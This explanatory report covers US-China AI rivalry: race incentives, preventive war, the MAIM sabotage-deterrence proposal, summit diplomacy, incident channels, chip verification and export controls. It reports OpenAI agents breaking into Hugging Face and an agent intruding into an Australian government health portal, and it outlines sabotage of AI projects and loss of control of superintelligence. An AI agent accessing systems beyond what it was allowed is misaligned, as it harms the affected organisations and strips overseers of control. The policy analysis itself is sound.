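China's published policies mostly concern how widely AI is used rather than how capable it is. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An older plan, from 2017, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing does want to lead in some sense. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence.

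Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and controls on AI that accompanied the nuclear arms race.

Chinese AI models are fairly close behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most capable American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The figure covers only released models, so it misses any lead from a model that a company keeps private, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to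 believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Such a small gap encourages both countries to hurry, because either could still end up ahead.

The two armies may also be in a narrower race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Hegseth's January memorandum sets the same aim for American forces. This race doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it could continue even if Beijing never tried to build one.

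The United States and China are competing in several contests, and only the US government openly describes a race with a single winner. The first step of the argument holds well enough for military speed and commercial advantage. For superintelligence, it is much better documented in Washington than in Beijing.

### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can push developers to skimp on safety and make cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.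 They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

Talk alone can start a race, depending on what each side would gain by racing against a rival that holds back. Suppose a state rates mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better when p is above two thirds. A campaign of speeches and reports that lowered p from 80 to 60 percent would therefore start a race, even though neither the technology nor the rival had changed.

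If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would race whatever it believed about its rival, and neither talk nor reassurance would change that. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters only when racing alone is worth 3. That case resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm races because it expects the other to. A leader who says that the winner takes everything is describing the case where racing alone is worth 5, and may persuade a rival that he believes it.

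A weakness of this argument is that a government may be right that its rival is racing, and false reassurance would then cause that government to fall behind. Better evidence about Chinese plans would help more than a change of vocabulary.

### Fear of a decisive lead

Rivalry could lead to a war before any AI system misbehaves. If one state seems about to gain a decisive advantage, the other may prefer to act while it still can. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars for this reason.

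Suppose a government thinks that attacking a rival's project would do its own country a third as much harm as living under a dominant rival, and would have an even chance of stopping the project. It would attack if it put the chance of the rival's dominance above two thirds (1/3 ÷ 1/2). Secrecy or boasting by the rival could push the government's estimate over that threshold even if the project was going badly.

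AI makes estimates of who would win a conflict unusually unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two states may each conclude that they would win. A cyberattack could also have crippled one side's forces before a confrontation without that side knowing. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

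There are good reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other over AI. Both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war over it. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible surge in a rival's AI could frighten a government just as much. Disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely, but it also makes a government unlikely to worry about losing control of it.

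Some people see a large American lead as the solution. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard and then use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the United States would then choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that it would, given the Trump administration's stated aim of global dominance in AI. The United States would also have to keep its lead until then, and China would have strong reasons to narrow it.

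### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to turn the fear of a decisive lead into a form of deterrence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

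1. A state learns that a rival is close to superintelligence, or to AI that can improve itself without people.
2. It expects to suffer either way. If the rival keeps control of the system, the rival can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone.
3. It therefore prepares to stop the project. It can start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing them.
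4. The rival foresees this, expects to lose its investment, and doesn't make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate their responses, build data centres away from cities, and let others see more of what they are doing. MAIM would substitute for the missing third step, because fear of sabotage would restrain states in place of a court.

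The first problem is seeing the project. Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can probably learn a good deal about the leading developers, since RAND judges that nobody can yet keep out the best state hackers. But stolen files may not show what a system will soon be able to do. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information than OpenAI had, and each improvement in a developer's security would reduce it further.

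A project is harder to stop if it can continue at any one of several sites. Suppose a developer trains a model across ten sites, and sabotage at each has an independent 80 percent chance of success. If the training needs all ten sites, an attacker is almost certain to interrupt it. If any one site can finish the job alone, the attacker has only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of stopping all ten. MAIM is therefore better suited to enormous training runs than to a discovery that lets a small cluster of chips do the same work. Sabotage also delays a project without removing the knowledge behind it, so the attacker would have to keep repeating it.

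The line that nobody may cross is even vaguer. Developers are handing AI research to their models gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. METR already attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration this year to help from AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully autonomous AI research as the critical danger, yet a company could go from automating half of its research to automating nine tenths without any single step that would justify an attack. Each government would draw the line where it suited its own interests, probably just ahead of its own progress.

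Past attacks give mixed evidence on escalation. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them without going to war. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret weapons programme, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would hit the territory of a nuclear power, which would have little time to judge whether a larger attack was coming.

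Despite its name, MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, so it needn't act on suspicion. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, when the evidence is weakest. The rival must also believe that it will be left in peace if it holds back, because if it expects sabotage anyway, it may as well hurry.

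Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could sabotage a rival's AI project effectively. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply that the strategy as a whole would probably fail. MAIM is a fairly convincing account of why the state that is behind would be tempted to sabotage the leader. It is much less convincing as a source of stability, because all four conditions would have to hold at once and in a crisis.

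### From the nuclear statement to Shenzhen

Diplomacy has so far produced statements and communication channels but no limits on AI development. It began with the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, those two summits led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks.

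China's commerce ministry says that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments then announced at the summit a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI".

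The United States and China differ more seriously on where their dialogue on AI should lead. China wants the UN to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next meeting to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods.

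Bessent announced the main result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA points out that the agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention weapons.

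| Date | What the leaders agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The software that informs the decision |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026, according to Bessent | A person takes part in every major military operation | Which operations are major, and what taking part means |

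TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If the first is enough, an officer could approve a campaign on Monday and let software choose 500 targets by Friday, and his government could truthfully say that a human had been involved.

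Trump went further on November 20. After long arguing that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. His shift fits the idea of distortion, which predicts that a president would reject a rule for his own companies but accept one that also binds China. The evidence is weak, though, because he has also said that he opposes any "globalist" control of AI, and he may never propose a rule.

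### What an incident channel could do

Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face on July 11 had instead broken into a Chinese hospital and shut it down. Beijing would have traced the attack to American computers, and Washington would have denied involvement. For the nine days it took OpenAI to understand what its agents had done, that denial would have been sincere but would not have helped. The new channel is meant for this kind of crisis, which could happen without hostile intent on either side. The possibility of sabotage under MAIM makes it worse, because each side would already half expect such an attack.

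The example also shows the channel's main limitation, that a government can only report what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold and probably technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country could be one trigger. Australia has since reported a case of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal.

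Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the channel was announced, nobody had said what would count as an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that ordered an attack could use it to claim that one of its AI agents had escaped. After a few false claims, the other government would have no reason to believe true ones.

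Crisis communication also requires each side to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Military contact has improved since then. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly, partly because of disagreements within the American administration.

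### Checking a limit

A channel for communicating about incidents doesn't restrict either country, so neither has much to gain by cheating. A limit on training powerful models would give both a reason to cheat, so inspectors would have to check what each country's declared chips were being used for and find any undeclared ones. They would have to do this without learning secrets that would help their own side.

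The first task may be feasible. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors a training record that reproduces the fingerprints. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer diverts one chip in a hundred to a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

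The calculation doesn't cover chips missing from the list. Inspectors could look for those by comparing factories' production records with declared stocks, which is practical while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. This comparison would become harder as China made more of its own chips, unless Chinese factories opened their records to inspectors too.

Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods would also undermine a limit based on chips. If the computing power needed for a given model fell by two thirds every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today, which inspectors could hardly miss, would need about 1,200 in four years and could easily escape their notice.

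Even a verifiable limit on AI would have to seem fair to the country that is behind. After the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks, Global Times called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. A cap that froze AI models at today's level would invite the same complaint.

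States can cooperate in some ways without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because it wanted Soviet weapons to be secure. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have a similar reason to share methods for controlling AI, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Such sharing is the most promising exception to the third step, although a method that makes a model more obedient could also make it a better weapon.

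### Chips and trust

American export controls are supposed to keep China behind in AI by denying it the best chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on the day the presidents met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

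Export controls probably slow Chinese developers for now, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200 chips because China is trying to make its own, and that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". He supports the controls, so his estimate deserves some caution. Trump has acknowledged the trade-off, saying that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

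One argument for controls on China is that a wider gap might make the leader more careful, as it does in the 2013 race model. But a leading American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer, which the controls don't slow at all. The controls could therefore ease pressure from Chinese competitors without much reducing the pressure from domestic ones.

The effect on trust is easier to predict. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. To Beijing, a measure that preserves an American lead looks much like one that prevents Chinese growth, which is the security dilemma again. Such a measure could also damage the AI talks directly, because they began within the trade negotiations, and the truce protecting those negotiations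 runs only until January 10, 2027.
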